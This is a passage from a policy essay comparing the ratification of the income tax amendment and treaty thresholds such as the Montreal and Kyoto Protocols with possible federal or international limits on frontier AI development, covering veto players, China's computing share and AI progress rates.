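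Several facts fit this explanation badly. Amodei asked for binding federal regulation in June, three months before the accord. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* set out principles for legislation and the steps Anthropic was already taking towards them (Amodei, 2026). A company that wanted delay would have little reason to ask for a law so often. OpenAI also gave something up by pausing in September, if its own account is right. The first deadlines under the accord fall within weeks, although they are easy to meet.

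The three explanations can all be partly true, and the companies differ. A wish for delay is the least likely explanation for Anthropic, which has supported specific laws, but because of its lead it would favor much the same policy out of sincere concern or self-interest. Delay fits OpenAI's record better, because it opposed the strictest state bill and has proposed limits that nobody can yet breach. Little can be inferred about the motives of Google, Meta, Nvidia or SpaceX from their signing the accord, since it committed them to so little. Better evidence will come in 2027, when each company can support or oppose a federal bill with penalties. A company that objects to details should be able to name the changes it wants, and then support the bill if Congress makes them.

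### A tax without signatures

Trump called the accord "almost like a constitution" and stressed that "the biggest people in the world signed that", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. The Sixteenth Amendment, by contrast, changed the Constitution itself, and the 1913 tax it authorized applied to anyone whose income exceeded the exemption, whether or not they had agreed to it. The first tax form listed a penalty of $20 to $1,000 for failing to return it by 1 March.

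If the income tax had followed the model of the accord, Taft might have invited the country's richest men to lunch, where they would have promised to set internal standards for their contributions, hire accountants to check them, and aim to review the results by the end of January. Some would probably have paid something, but the government could not have planned a budget around these payments, and the men who stayed away would have owed nothing.

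Congress also did not need to know whether rich opponents of the income tax objected to its details, wanted to burden someone else or were stalling. Their motives mattered while they lobbied, and some of that lobbying shaped the deductions in the 1913 law, but once the tax was in force they owed it regardless of their views. Under the accord, a developer's motives continue to matter because the developer can stop complying whenever it changes its mind.

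Compulsion would affect the developers differently from rich taxpayers, however. The income tax left a rich person with less money, no matter how many others paid it. In the game above, a fine that stopped both companies from racing would raise each company's result from 2 points to 6. If the real costs and dangers are similar to those in the game, the developers would gain more from a law that did not need their consent than from the accord they signed.

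## Treaties that take effect once enough countries join

An American limit would have little power over Chinese developers, so opponents argue that it would let foreign companies take the lead in AI. A treaty that took effect only once enough countries had joined could meet this objection, because no government would have to restrict its developers first.

### The argument from foreign competition

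If Congress slowed American developers while Chinese ones kept going, the Chinese companies would catch up and then overtake them. The world would get the same dangerous systems a little later, and China's government would gain the military and economic power that comes with them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has made a version of this argument, saying that the American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that are being used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

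Some people who want limits share the worry. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) noted that when Dario Amodei called for slower development in September, he also argued that a Chinese advantage in AI would endanger American security.

How much of their lead American developers would lose depends on the form of the limit. Suppose they are eight months ahead. If a law requires three months of testing before each release, the lead in released models shrinks to five months and stays there. If a law instead halves the pace of development, the lead shrinks by half a month every month and disappears after 16 months. The argument is therefore much stronger against the SAFE AI Act's possible limits on growth than against testing.

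The United States also has far more computing power than China. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, whose figures include the chips China makes itself. Epoch expects Huawei, the main Chinese chipmaker, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Bessent thinks China's chip industry is probably "many years behind", which gives him weaker grounds for refusing any delay. But the large US lead in chips has not produced an equally large lead in models, since the best Chinese models are only months behind.

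Chinese developers also learn from American ones by reading their research and training on their models' answers, so slowing American developers might slow Chinese ones too, though nobody knows by how much.

People also disagree about whether the worse danger is a hostile government using AI as a weapon or a system that nobody can control. It matters a great deal who builds the strongest system first if the worse danger is a hostile government, but an uncontrollable American system is no safer than a Chinese one. Someone who fears loss of control more should still worry about a limit that applies only in the United States, because a Chinese developer could build the uncontrollable system instead.

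### What a threshold does

Most large treaties have an entry-into-force threshold, the number or kind of countries that must ratify before the treaty takes effect. A government can therefore ratify early without being bound alone.

A treaty threshold is weaker than the rule for amending the Constitution. The Sixteenth Amendment applied in all 48 states once 36 had ratified it, whereas a treaty that has taken effect binds only the countries that ratified it. The drafters therefore have to decide which countries' membership is essential and what happens to countries that stay out.

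| Treaty | Ratifications needed | Took effect | Measures against outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 11, covering two thirds of estimated world consumption of the controlled chemicals in 1986 | January 1989 | Trade bans |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | 55, including industrial countries with 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990 | February 2005 | None |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | All 44 countries on a list | Not in force | None |

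### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The most important were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. The original text required countries to freeze consumption at its 1986 level and then cut it in steps to half that level.

American companies had already faced stricter rules than their foreign competitors. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, while much of Europe kept using them. In 1986 the main American industry group endorsed an international limit, partly because it feared further American rules that its foreign competitors would escape. The Senate approved the Montreal Protocol in 1988 by 83 votes to 0.

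The protocol also encouraged countries to join by restricting trade with non-members. Within a year of its taking effect, members had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members, and a later amendment banned exports to them. Members also agreed to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and to stop importing those products from non-members. Members could exempt a non-member from the bans if they found that it was obeying the limits.

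These rules had more effect as more countries joined the treaty. If few of the countries a refrigerator maker exports to have joined, its government loses little by staying out. Once nearly all of them have joined, the company has almost no export markets left. Much like the fine in the game between two companies, the trade bans made it less profitable to carry on while others held back.

Poorer countries also wanted money to help them switch to other chemicals. In 1990 the members set up a fund of $160 million over three years for this, and promised another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every country in the United Nations had ratified the protocol by 2009.

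Members can also use a two-thirds vote to tighten the cuts for chemicals already covered, subject to further conditions. The decision binds every country that has consented to join, including those that voted against it. Members have preferred to agree by consensus, but the rule prevents a single member from blocking a stricter limit.

The Montreal Protocol had advantages that an AI treaty would lack. A few companies made most CFCs, and they were developing substitutes that they could sell instead. A frontier developer has no obvious substitute for a more capable model.

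### The Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol set limits on greenhouse gases for industrial countries only. In July 1997, five months before negotiators finished it, the US Senate resolved 95 to 0 that the United States should not sign a climate treaty that set limits for industrial countries but none for developing ones over the same period. The Clinton administration signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate. President George W. Bush rejected it in March 2001, objecting that it exempted China and India.

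At first no country could block the Kyoto Protocol alone. To take effect, it had to be ratified by countries that produced at least 55 percent of the industrial countries' 1990 emissions. Refusals could therefore total up to 45 percent, and the largest emitter, the United States, had 36.1 percent. After the United States withdrew and Australia, with 2.1 percent, also refused, the remaining countries had 61.8 percent. Further refusals totaling more than 6.8 percent would then have kept the protocol from taking effect.

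Russia had 17.4 percent and Japan had 8.5 percent, so each gained a veto. Japan ratified in 2002. By 2004 the ratifications covered 44.2 percent, and only Russia could raise the total to the required share.

Russia used its position to bargain. In late 2001 the other countries nearly doubled the credit it could claim for carbon absorbed by its managed forests. In May 2004 the European Union agreed terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization, and President Putin said Russia would speed up ratification. Russia ratified that November, and the protocol took effect 90 days later. Compliance was likely to cost Russia little, because the protocol limited its emissions to their 1990 level, and they had fallen by about a third when Soviet industry collapsed.

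The treaty's entry into force did not bind the United States. China had ratified, but the protocol set no limit on its emissions, which soon passed America's. The senators of 1997 were right that a treaty without limits on China would leave out a large and growing share of emissions, but the American refusal to join did not slow China's emissions either.

### The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty

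The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear explosions. It can take effect only once all 44 countries listed in the treaty have ratified it. These countries took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. The requirement was meant to ensure that no country able to build a bomb stayed out while the rest gave up testing.

India objected during the negotiations to being on the list and said it would not sign. The negotiating conference worked by consensus, so India could stop it from adopting the text. Supporters instead took the treaty to the UN General Assembly, which approved it by 158 to 3 in September 1996, but the treaty still could not take effect without India's ratification.

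The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, when it needed two thirds in favour. Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in November 2023, saying it wanted to match the American position. That left nine of the 44 missing:

- **Signed but not ratified:** China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States
- **Never signed:** India, North Korea and Pakistan

About 178 countries had ratified by then, enough to meet almost any ordinary threshold. The members can hold conferences to encourage the others to ratify, but the treaty doesn't let them waive the list.

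The treaty has still had some effect. Most nuclear powers stopped testing in the 1990s, though India and Pakistan tested in 1998 and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. An interim organisation in Vienna has built most of a planned network of 321 monitoring stations, and the network detected the North Korean explosions. Countries can therefore build a system for checking compliance with a limit before the limit becomes law.

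### Who could block an AI treaty

An AI treaty could set its threshold for taking effect as the Kyoto Protocol did, but count shares of computing power instead of emissions. By Epoch's figures, the remaining countries would hold 28 percent of the world's AI computing power if the United States refused to join, and about 90 percent if China refused.

| Share required | If the United States refuses | If China refuses |
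|---|---|---|
| 55 percent | Cannot start | Can start |
| Two thirds | Cannot start | Can start |
| 95 percent | Cannot start | Cannot start |

The United States would have a veto under all three rules. It could meet the first two by itself, so a treaty with no minimum number of countries could take effect with the United States as its only member. China would have a veto by itself only if the threshold were above 90 percent, but it could block a treaty with a lower threshold if some other countries also refused to join.

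However, a treaty without China would not answer the argument from foreign competition. American negotiators would almost certainly insist that China join before the treaty takes effect, either by setting a very high threshold or by naming China as a required member, as the test-ban treaty does. Both countries would then have a veto, the United States because of its chips and China because the United States would not accept a limit without it.

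The treaty could also count computing power by who owns the chips instead of where they are. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, all American companies, owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If the treaty counted only the training of frontier models, the United States and China would account for nearly all of it, as Poleg shows in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*. Third countries would then matter even less to whether the treaty took effect.

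China's share is uncertain because of smuggling. Epoch's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, within a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle estimate is about a third of China's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts world capacity at 17.1 million, so China would have about 12 percent. With the highest smuggling estimate, it would have about 17 percent and could keep a treaty with a threshold above 83 percent from taking effect.

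The same uncertainty matters more for checking compliance. At a typical efficiency, 290,000 H100s working together could perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in several American bills, in about ten days. Smuggled chips are probably scattered over many sites, which makes such a run harder. But even at the lowest estimate, there is enough hidden computing power to exceed that threshold, and seismic stations can't detect a violation as they can a nuclear test.

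Trade measures modelled on the Montreal Protocol would probably centre on chips. One Taiwanese company makes most of the chips in the world's AI data centres, so a group of countries that included the United States and Taiwan could put great pressure on countries that didn't join. But the United States has already imposed many of the restrictions it could threaten China with. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened them again, including on chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. The United States could offer to relax the restrictions if China joined, but more chips would make it easier for China to break the agreement. It is hard to imagine Taiwan joining a similar threat against the United States, because it relies on American military support.

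The United States and China might also want different kinds of limit. A fixed ceiling on capability stops the leader first and lets the follower catch up, so China would presumably prefer it. The United States would presumably prefer a limit on the rate of growth, which keeps the gap roughly as it is.

Even if they agreed, the treaty would need the consent of 67 US senators. If Democrats hold 56 seats, as projected, 11 Republicans would have to join them, the same number needed to override a veto. Unlike an override, the Senate's consent would not bind the president, who could still refuse to ratify the treaty. Congress could instead approve an international agreement by ordinary statute, but the president would still have to negotiate it.

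### The appeal to the United Nations

On 23 September 2026, Amodei, Sam Altman and Clément Delangue, who runs the AI company Hugging Face, addressed the UN Security Council at a meeting France convened. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that Amodei asked countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. Altman asked for international standards, fast and accurate incident reports, and secure channels for sharing them.

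Altman also said that beating rival companies was no reason for "rash decisions" and that OpenAI had slowed down alone before. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) pointed out that both companies had released new models in the week or so since they first called for a slowdown. Neither man proposed a ceiling on capability or a rule for when an agreement should take effect.

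Unlike a treaty, a binding UN Security Council resolution applies to every UN member, including those that object. In 2004 the Council used this power to require all countries to outlaw helping terrorists obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A resolution needs nine of the 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto it.

The United States immediately refused. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the council that worries about control did not justify pausing AI or constraining it with a "new global governance structure". The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects" global regulation of AI, and that it was far ahead of China and would stay ahead.

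### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

China speaks more favourably about international rules. In July Xi Jinping called for shared governance rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But when the American executives called for a slowdown in September, a foreign ministry spokesman criticised "fear-mongering" and "vicious competition". He called for open and inclusive development and did not offer to slow down. China risks little by supporting common rules while the United States is refusing them, so Xi's statements are weak evidence of what he would sign.

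The two governments have agreed on smaller things. After Xi's visit to Washington in September, they announced a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and a dialogue that would meet by November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose. The American proposal for the channel had left out chip export controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

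Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That could be useful groundwork, since two countries that test models differently would struggle to tell whether either had crossed a limit.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Trump repeated his opposition to global regulation at the summit. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed not to launch any major military operation without human involvement. Xinhua's account mentions no such agreement, so the evidence for it is mainly Bessent's word. In any case, it would restrict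 how armies use AI but leave companies free to build more capable models.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami. Britain takes over the G20 in 2027, and its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, has promised to make AI central to the discussions and seek a single set of global safety standards. But the G20 works by consensus, so either the United States or China could block those standards too.

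## What the cases share and where the comparison breaks

Unlike the G20, the states did not need consensus in 1913. Twelve of them could have refused the income tax amendment, and it would still have applied to them. The cases also differ in how long they took and in whether supporters could try again after a refusal.

| Case | Who must agree | Blocking minority | Does it bind those who refuse? | Can supporters try again? | Time taken | How to undo it |
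|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income tax amendment | Two thirds of Congress, then 36 of 48 states | 13 states | Yes | Yes, at every session | 43 months | Another amendment |
| Prohibition amendment | The same | 13 states | Yes | Yes, for seven years | 13 months | Another amendment, as in 1933 |
| Federal AI law | House majority, 60 senators, the President | 41 senators, or the President | Yes | Yes, but with the same President until January 2029 | Not yet passed | Another law |
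| California's SB 53 | Legislature and governor | The governor | Yes | Yes | 12 months after the veto of SB 1047 | Another law, or federal preemption |
| White House accord | Each company, for itself | One company, for itself | No | Yes | Signed in a day | A company stops complying |
| Montreal Protocol | 11 countries with two thirds of consumption | Countries with over a third of consumption | No, but they face trade bans | Yes | 16 months | A member withdraws |
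| Kyoto Protocol | 55 countries, including industrial ones with 55 percent of that group's emissions | Industrial countries with over 45 percent | No | Yes | 86 months | A member withdraws |
| Nuclear test-ban treaty | All 44 listed countries | One listed country | No | Yes | Not in force after 30 years | A member withdraws |

The President and California's governor appear as sole blockers because overrides are so rare.

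The number of consents a measure needs is a poor guide to how hard it is to pass. The test-ban treaty has 35 of the 44 ratifications it needs, or about 80 percent. Under the Constitution's three-quarters rule, 33 would have been enough and the treaty would be in force.

### The arithmetic of thresholds

Suppose each actor decides independently and has the same probability of agreeing. If all six companies must agree, their chance of success is that probability raised to the sixth power. The states' chance of success is the probability that at least 36 of 48 agree.

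| Chance that each actor agrees | At least 36 of 48 states agree | All six companies agree |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | Under 0.1 percent | 2 percent |
| 60 percent | 2 percent | 5 percent |
| 70 percent | 28 percent | 12 percent |
| 80 percent | 85 percent | 26 percent |
| 90 percent | Over 99 percent | 53 percent |

When many states vote, the share that ratifies is usually close to the average state's chance of ratifying. If each of the 48 states has an 80 percent chance, about 38 should ratify, give or take three, and the amendment needs only 36. If each has a 60 percent chance, about 29 should ratify, seven short of the requirement. A three-quarters rule with many voters therefore makes success likely when agreement is fairly broad and very unlikely when there is moderate doubt.

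Six companies have no such margin, because all of them must agree. To match the states' 85 percent chance of success, each company would have to be about 97 percent likely to agree. The companies have better odds than the states only when each actor's chance of agreeing is below roughly 63 percent, and in that range both groups will almost certainly fail.

These are not estimates for real states or companies. Rhode Island was never going to be as willing to ratify as Texas, and all six companies signed the White House accord, which required little of them.

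The states also did not decide independently. Buenker traces ratification to two linked nationwide movements, one of which pushed for fairer and more predictable taxes at every level of government. The 1910 elections then moved many legislatures in the same direction. Suppose a favourable election gives each state an 80 percent chance of ratifying, an unfavourable one gives each state a 40 percent chance, and the two are equally likely. If each state instead decided independently, with the average chance of 60 percent, the amendment would have a 2 percent chance of passing. When the election moves the states together, the amendment has about a 43 percent chance, nearly all of it from the favourable result.

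Shared swings can also lower the chance of ratification. If each state's chance of ratifying averages 80 percent because a good election makes ratification certain and a bad one cuts the chance to 60 percent, the amendment's chance falls from 85 percent to about 51 percent. A national swing is a greater risk to a measure that is already likely to pass than to one that is unlikely to pass.

A group that needs unanimity is always more likely to agree when its members' decisions move together, because the group then behaves more like one actor. The six companies' chance of agreement rises from 5 to 13 percent in the first example and from 26 to 52 percent in the second. Developers watch each other closely, and a serious accident at one could frighten all of them, so their chances of agreeing on a limit are probably better than the figures that assume independent decisions. But a breakthrough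 that makes racing look more profitable could also turn them all against a limit at once.

### Refusals that did not last

A state that rejected the income tax amendment could vote on it again, but a state that ratified it was generally thought unable to rescind its ratification. The number of ratifications could therefore only rise.

The main precedent for whether a state can withdraw its ratification is the Fourteenth Amendment, which guaranteed citizenship and equal protection after the Civil War. Ohio and New Jersey ratified it, then voted early in 1868 to withdraw, and New Jersey's legislature repeated its withdrawal over the governor's veto. Secretary of State William Seward wrote that no law let him decide whether a legislature could withdraw its approval. Congress counted both states anyway. According to the Jack Miller Center's *The Fourteenth Amendment*, Seward knew of the difficulty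 and waited for Alabama and Georgia to ratify as well. The precedent is weaker because their ratifications made the two disputed ones matter less. Since 1939, the Supreme Court has left such questions largely to Congress.

A ratchet can have a very large effect. Suppose each state has an even chance of ratifying at each session, and a ratification can't be undone. After one session, the amendment has less than one chance in a thousand of having enough states. After two, each state has a 75 percent chance of having ratified, and the amendment's chance is 58 percent. After three, the amendment's chance is over 99 percent. If later votes could cancel earlier ones, each state's chance of being counted as ratified would still be 50 percent after the third session, and the amendment would almost certainly lack the votes.

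Real legislatures were less changeable than that, since one that had refused was more likely than others to refuse again, and some never changed. But repeat votes mattered in 1913. Thirty-eight states had ratified by 3 February, and three of them, Arkansas, New York and apparently Ohio, had earlier rejected the amendment. Without those three, the count would have been 35, one short of the number required, though New Jersey ratified the next day. New York's Assembly defeated the amendment by two votes in 1910. Ekirch reports that in 1911 the Assembly approved it by 81 to 42 and the Senate by 35 to 16.

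Congress can likewise send a president a bill more than once, but if President Trump vetoes an AI law in 2027 because he dislikes limits on AI, he will probably dislike the next one too. An election changed New York's Assembly in less than a year, while the presidency cannot change hands by election until January 2029.

A second attempt also tends to require more concessions when one person decides. The state legislatures that changed their minds about the income tax amendment ratified the same text they had rejected. Governor Newsom changed his mind about frontier AI legislation within a year, but only after the legislature had replaced a duty of care with disclosure requirements.

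Under the accord, a company's agreement can lapse at any time. If each of the six companies has a 90 percent chance of staying committed through any given year, the chance that all six are still committed after three years is 15 percent. Treaties have a milder version of this problem. For example, Russia revoked its ratification of the test ban in 2023.

### Fewer people to persuade

Tsebelis's theory implies that a limit on AI should be easier to pass if fewer veto players have to agree to it.

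*The Role of Veto Players in Economic Reform* (Gehlbach and Malesky 2007) shows that this can fail even within the theory, because adding a veto player can also change who writes the proposal. On the earlier scale of AI rules from 0 to 10, with current law at 2, a president who wants 4 and can act alone moves the law to 4. If the House, which wants 7, writes the proposal and both must agree, the president accepts anything closer to 4 than current law is. The House can therefore move the law to almost 6, nearly twice the change the president would make alone.

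This works only if the president and the House want to move the law in the same direction. If the law already stood at 5, the president would want to loosen it and the House would want to tighten it, so it would stay at 5.

Gehlbach and Malesky tested the idea on 24 formerly communist countries in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, using yearly scores for eight kinds of economic reform. Early in the transition, when most leaders agreed that state socialism had to end, countries with more veto players reformed more. After the first reforms, when agreement broke down, having more veto players was associated with less change. Countries near Western Europe may have had both stronger parliaments and more reason to reform, so most estimates control for such starting conditions, including each capital's distance from Vienna or Berlin.

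The Trump administration has been setting much of federal AI policy by itself, through the accord and export controls. If Trump wants somewhat stricter rules than the present ones, a Democratic Congress that writes the bill could therefore produce stricter rules than he would choose alone. On preemption, he and many Democrats want to move in opposite directions, so the second half of the finding applies.

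Opponents also benefit when they have few people to persuade. *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder 1996) shows that a larger coalition can take fewer favours to hold together than one with no votes to spare, if the other side gets the last chance to lure members away. For example, sponsors of an AI bill might win senators with favours, such as a project in their state, and opponents might then offer up to 12 favours to stop it. Cloture takes 60 votes.

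| Senators in the coalition | Senators the opponents must win over | Favours each member needs to stay | Total cost to the sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 12 | 720 |
| 65 | 6 | 2 | 130 |
| 71 | 12 | 1 | 71 |

With exactly 60 senators, the opponents can offer all 12 favours to any one of them, so the sponsors must match that offer for all 60. With 71, the opponents must spread the 12 favours over 12 senators. The example leaves out what senators think of the bill. In practice, the last eleven would be the most reluctant and would ask for more, so the sponsors would stop short of 71, the number that requires the fewest favours in this example.

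To block the income tax amendment, opponents had to keep at least one legislative chamber in each of 13 states from ratifying it, over several years and repeated votes. An AI company that wants to stop a federal bill in 2027 can focus on persuading the president to veto it, just as it could lobby a governor to veto a state bill.

When every company must agree to a limit, the last to sign can also demand a great deal. Suppose the limit would be worth 4 points to each of six companies and five have already agreed. The sixth could demand almost 20 points, everything the other five stand to gain, so each company has a reason to sign last. Under the three-quarters rule, the amendment could pass without a state that demanded too much. Bishop-Henchman (2009), in *Happy Birthday to the Sixteenth Amendment*, names New Mexico as the 36th state, but Delaware and Wyoming ratified on the same day, so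 none of the three could have demanded much for its vote.

Meeting one person's demands may still be easier than persuading many people. The changes Governor Hochul demanded removed much of the RAISE Act, but New York had a law six months after its legislature first voted. Supporters of a federal limit need to win over far fewer people than supporters of the income tax did, but they have much less protection if one of those people refuses or demands major concessions.

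### A power to tax and a limit on conduct

Legislators could vote for the Sixteenth Amendment without knowing what tax would follow, but a limit on frontier developers has to specify what a company may not do, or let a regulator specify it. A short law that left every detail to a regulator would be closest to the amendment's method, but companies could challenge it in court as too vague, and the fight over details would resume when the regulator wrote its rules.

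Cheating also affects the two measures differently. If a tenth of the people who owed income tax in 1913 had hidden their income, the government would have lost perhaps a tenth of the revenue. If five of six developers obey a limit on capability and the sixth builds a dangerous system, the limit may have failed completely. Some AI rules are more like the tax. When a company reports its accidents, for example, the regulator learns something even if other companies don't comply.

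People could see what the income tax would do for them. When the states ratified the amendment, the *Springfield Republican*, a Massachusetts newspaper that Ekirch quotes, gave the credit to the West and South, where few people had incomes of $5,000 or more. Most voters there stood to gain a little without paying the tax.

An AI limit benefits voters by reducing the chance of a disaster that might not have happened anyway. A law that cut the risk of an accident killing a million Americans from 2 percent to 1 percent would save 10,000 lives on average. But nobody could identify a person it had saved, and if no accident occurred, opponents could say the law had been unnecessary. Meanwhile, people who use AI would notice a delayed or weakened product. Supporters of an AI limit therefore have a harder case to make than the income tax's supporters had, unless visible accidents persuade voters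 first.

The tax also had the advantage of permanence. In 1909 Senator Norris Brown of Nebraska argued for an amendment rather than a new statute because, in Ekirch's account, he doubted that any court decision on so volatile an issue would last. Once the states had ratified the amendment, any 13 of them could block its repeal, and the country has repealed only one amendment.

An AI statute would be easier to undo than a constitutional amendment, but it would still have some protection. A later Congress would need the President's signature and normally 60 senators to repeal it, so a minority of 41 senators could block repeal. Gehlbach and Malesky (2010) argue in *The Contribution of Veto Players to Economic Reform* that having several veto players, whose agreement is needed to change policy, can weaken special interests during reform and then make the reform harder to reverse. Veto players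 would protect the statute's text better than its enforcement, which would still depend on the administration.

Limits on AI could be too permanent, since a sensible threshold may be out of date within two years. *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs* describes a widespread view that being able to change a policy conflicts with being able to sustain it. The income tax avoided much of this conflict by accident, because the power to tax was in the Constitution, where opponents could hardly remove it, while Congress could change the rates and exemptions by ordinary law. Congress could approximate this for AI with a statute that creates a licensing system and lets the regulator raise or lower the thresholds.

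### Forty-three months

Ratifying the amendment took about 43 months, and Congress took eight more to pass the income tax. For a permanent tax, the delay meant a few years of lost revenue, but AI changes much faster than incomes did in 1909.

METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks now doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, 43 months would allow about 12 doublings, a roughly 4,000-fold increase. The best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours. Twelve more doublings would raise that to about 110,000 hours, more than 50 years of full-time work for one person.

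No one has tasks that could test that last number, so it should not be read as a forecast. The doubling rate has held up fairly well. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, which would mean 11 to 13 doublings in 43 months. The horizons were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human completion times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way.

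Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. The tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This made some of the past growth in time horizons easier, but today's models are already well beyond that range, so the finding gives little reason to discount the next few doublings.

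A more serious objection is that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At a success rate of 80 percent, the estimated task lengths were 33 times as long as what OpenAI's models could handle in practice, and 41 times as long for Google. At METR's pace, a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months. A fixed lag of that size would only postpone the problem, but Naam also finds that the length of tasks OpenAI's models can handle in practice is growing more slowly than METR's trend, so the gap is widening.

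Some forecasters expect the decisive changes in AI well before any amendment could take effect. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow down. The forecast relies heavily on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. If Congress proposed an amendment in January 2027 and the states took as long as they did with the income tax, ratification would finish in August 2030. Even if they moved as fast as they did on Prohibition, it would finish in February 2028.

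Supporters of the income tax also needed much of the time they took. With less time, New York could not have voted again after an election, and most legislatures would have met only once. The ratchet helps supporters who can wait, which people who think dangerous systems are a year or two away cannot do. Fast AI progress could also speed up the politics, as it did when the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model persuaded Representative Trahan to work with a Republican. But a limit enacted after someone has built an uncontrollable system may be useless, whereas a tax enacted late still raises money.

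### Could opponents misjudge again?

The ratification threshold helps explain how experienced politicians could have been so wrong in 1909. An opponent who thought each state had a 60 percent chance of ratifying would have given the amendment a 2 percent chance. If the true figure for each state was 80 percent, the amendment's chance was 85 percent, so a moderate error about each legislature would have produced a very large error about the result. If six companies must all agree, the same error about each company changes the chance of agreement only from 5 percent to 26 percent.

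Opponents of an AI law also have less to predict. The Regulars had to predict how dozens of state legislatures would vote, including some not yet elected, with no deadline for ratification. Today's lobbyists can ask the White House what the President will sign and count votes senator by senator. They can still be wrong, since Trump went from trying to block state AI laws to forcing a company to withdraw its models within about a year. But they usually discover an error about a single bill before the final vote, while they can still change sides, as Senator Cruz did over the moratorium.

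A concession like the one made in 1909 would have to harm its makers only if something they did not expect happened later. The White House accord is an obvious candidate. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Some of the companies may have expected no legislation to follow from the accord's line about turning the steps into law over time.

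But that line doesn't start any process, because no legislature has to vote on it. The accord could still backfire, though more slowly. Once the companies have hired auditors and set up board committees, they will find it hard to tell Congress that mandatory audits are unworkable.

A conditional treaty would be closer to the amendment. An American politician who dislikes limits could support a treaty that takes effect only if China joins, believing that China never will. If China then joined, perhaps in return for access to chips, that politician would have helped create a limit binding on both countries. The Trump administration has so far rejected even a conditional promise, so it may see this risk.

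In the most likely version, opponents accept a power they expect nobody to use. A Republican senator might agree in 2027 to let the Commerce Department limit the growth of AI capabilities, confident that Trump's appointees would never do it. Voters worried about AI would give the senator credit, and the companies would notice no difference. But the power would still exist in January 2029, when a new president could appoint a secretary who wanted to use it, and opponents would need a new law to take it away.
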